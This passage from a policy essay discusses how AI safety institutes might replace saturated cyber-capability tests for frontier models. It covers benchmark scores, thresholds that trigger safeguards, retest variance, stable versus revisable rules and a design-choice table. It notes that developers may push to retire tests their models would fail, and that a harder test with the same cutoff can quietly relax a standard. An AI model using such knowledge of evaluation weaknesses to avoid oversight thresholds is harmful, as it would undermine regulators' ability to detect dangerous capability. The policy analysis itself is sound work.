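In months 2 to 6, each institute tries one candidate test on the next six models, and the developers run the old test as well. Everyone records predictions first. The candidates are a better-defended network, a set of recent software flaws, and attacks on real software and hardware like those in the FrontierCyber test, which Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of FrontierCyber's easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither solved any in the top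 category, so better models have room to score higher. But both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the institutes would have to check the difficulty ratings.

Suppose six models take three candidate tests. All six beat the better-defended network, so that test doesn't separate them. Scores on the recent flaws change greatly when a second institute repeats the test. Scores on the third test vary between models, the second institute can reproduce them, and results from the old test predict them poorly. The third test would be the best choice, although six models are too few to be sure.

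In month 7, the governments have to decide what score on the new test should require safeguards. If they kept the old mark of 50%, a model that had beaten the old network every time might score 40% and avoid the requirement only because the new test is harder. They could instead set the mark low enough to include every model that needed safeguards under the old test, and raise it only if evidence from real attacks supports that.

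In month 9, after a 30-day objection period, all three governments switch to the new test on the same day. Models already under evaluation finish under the old test. If one government objects and keeps the old test, developers run both, which costs them little.

If the first five models had all failed instead, the institutes would have to be more careful. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten attempts about one time in 20, and evaluators might have set too low a limit on how much text the model could generate. A later model may also pass a test that its predecessor always failed, as happened with AISI's hardest network. The institutes should therefore raise the limit and add an easier test to see whether models are getting close to passing.

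Nine months is fast for the ICH but slow compared with models' recent progress on AISI's networks, so the institutes would need to have the next test ready before the current one fails.

### The case for stable rules

Making rules easy to revise can also make them easy to weaken. Abraham and Reed accused drug regulators and companies of using talk of innovation to justify weaker standards. Similarly, an AI developer whose model is about to do badly on a test has an incentive to call the test outdated, and a government that wants AI investment may agree. ICH requires consensus, which at least makes a good test hard to remove.

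Developers need to know the rules before they plan a release, and frequent changes are hardest on small companies with few staff to track them. Regulators also need some stability, because they can't easily tell whether models are becoming more dangerous if the test changes every few months.

This is a strong argument for keeping the duty to evaluate, and the level of risk that requires action, hard to change, but a weaker one for keeping the tests hard to change. *The Benchmark Ceiling* points out that a high score can lose its meaning over time even when evaluators calculate it correctly. If a regulator had kept the old ExploitBench questions, it would have had a stable measure with no room to show that the next model was more dangerous than GPT-6 Astra.

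One compromise is to let technical institutes replace tests quickly while elected governments decide, more slowly and in public, how much risk is acceptable. But the two decisions are hard to separate completely. If a model passes by scoring below a set limit on a test of dangerous capabilities, for example, switching to a harder test with the same limit can relax the standard. Governments could also make it easier to add a test than to remove one, but developers would then face a growing number of tests, as drug companies do.

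### Which choices suit tests and which suit reports

The same design choice can work well for AI testing rules and badly for reporting rules, or the reverse. Tests become less useful over time, and evaluators can often run a new one alongside the old at modest cost. Reports become more useful as they accumulate, and every change of format makes old and new ones harder to compare.

| Design choice | Tests | Reports |
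|---|---|---|
| Leave the method open | Yes, with common scoring where possible | Only in free-text sections, since readers need the same fields |
| Harmonise early | The question only | Yes |
| Accept old and new together | Yes, for long enough to compare them | Briefly, because developers may have to write everything twice |
| Predict results in advance | Yes | No, but try a new format on a few real cases first |
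| Set an expiry date | Yes, for named tests | No, a regular review is enough |
| Issue quick clarifications | Yes, for limits and fresh test questions | Yes, for new codes and optional fields |
| Switch on the same day | Helpful | Very important |
| Give independent experts a seat | Yes, especially in choosing what to compare | Yes, especially in deciding what to publish |
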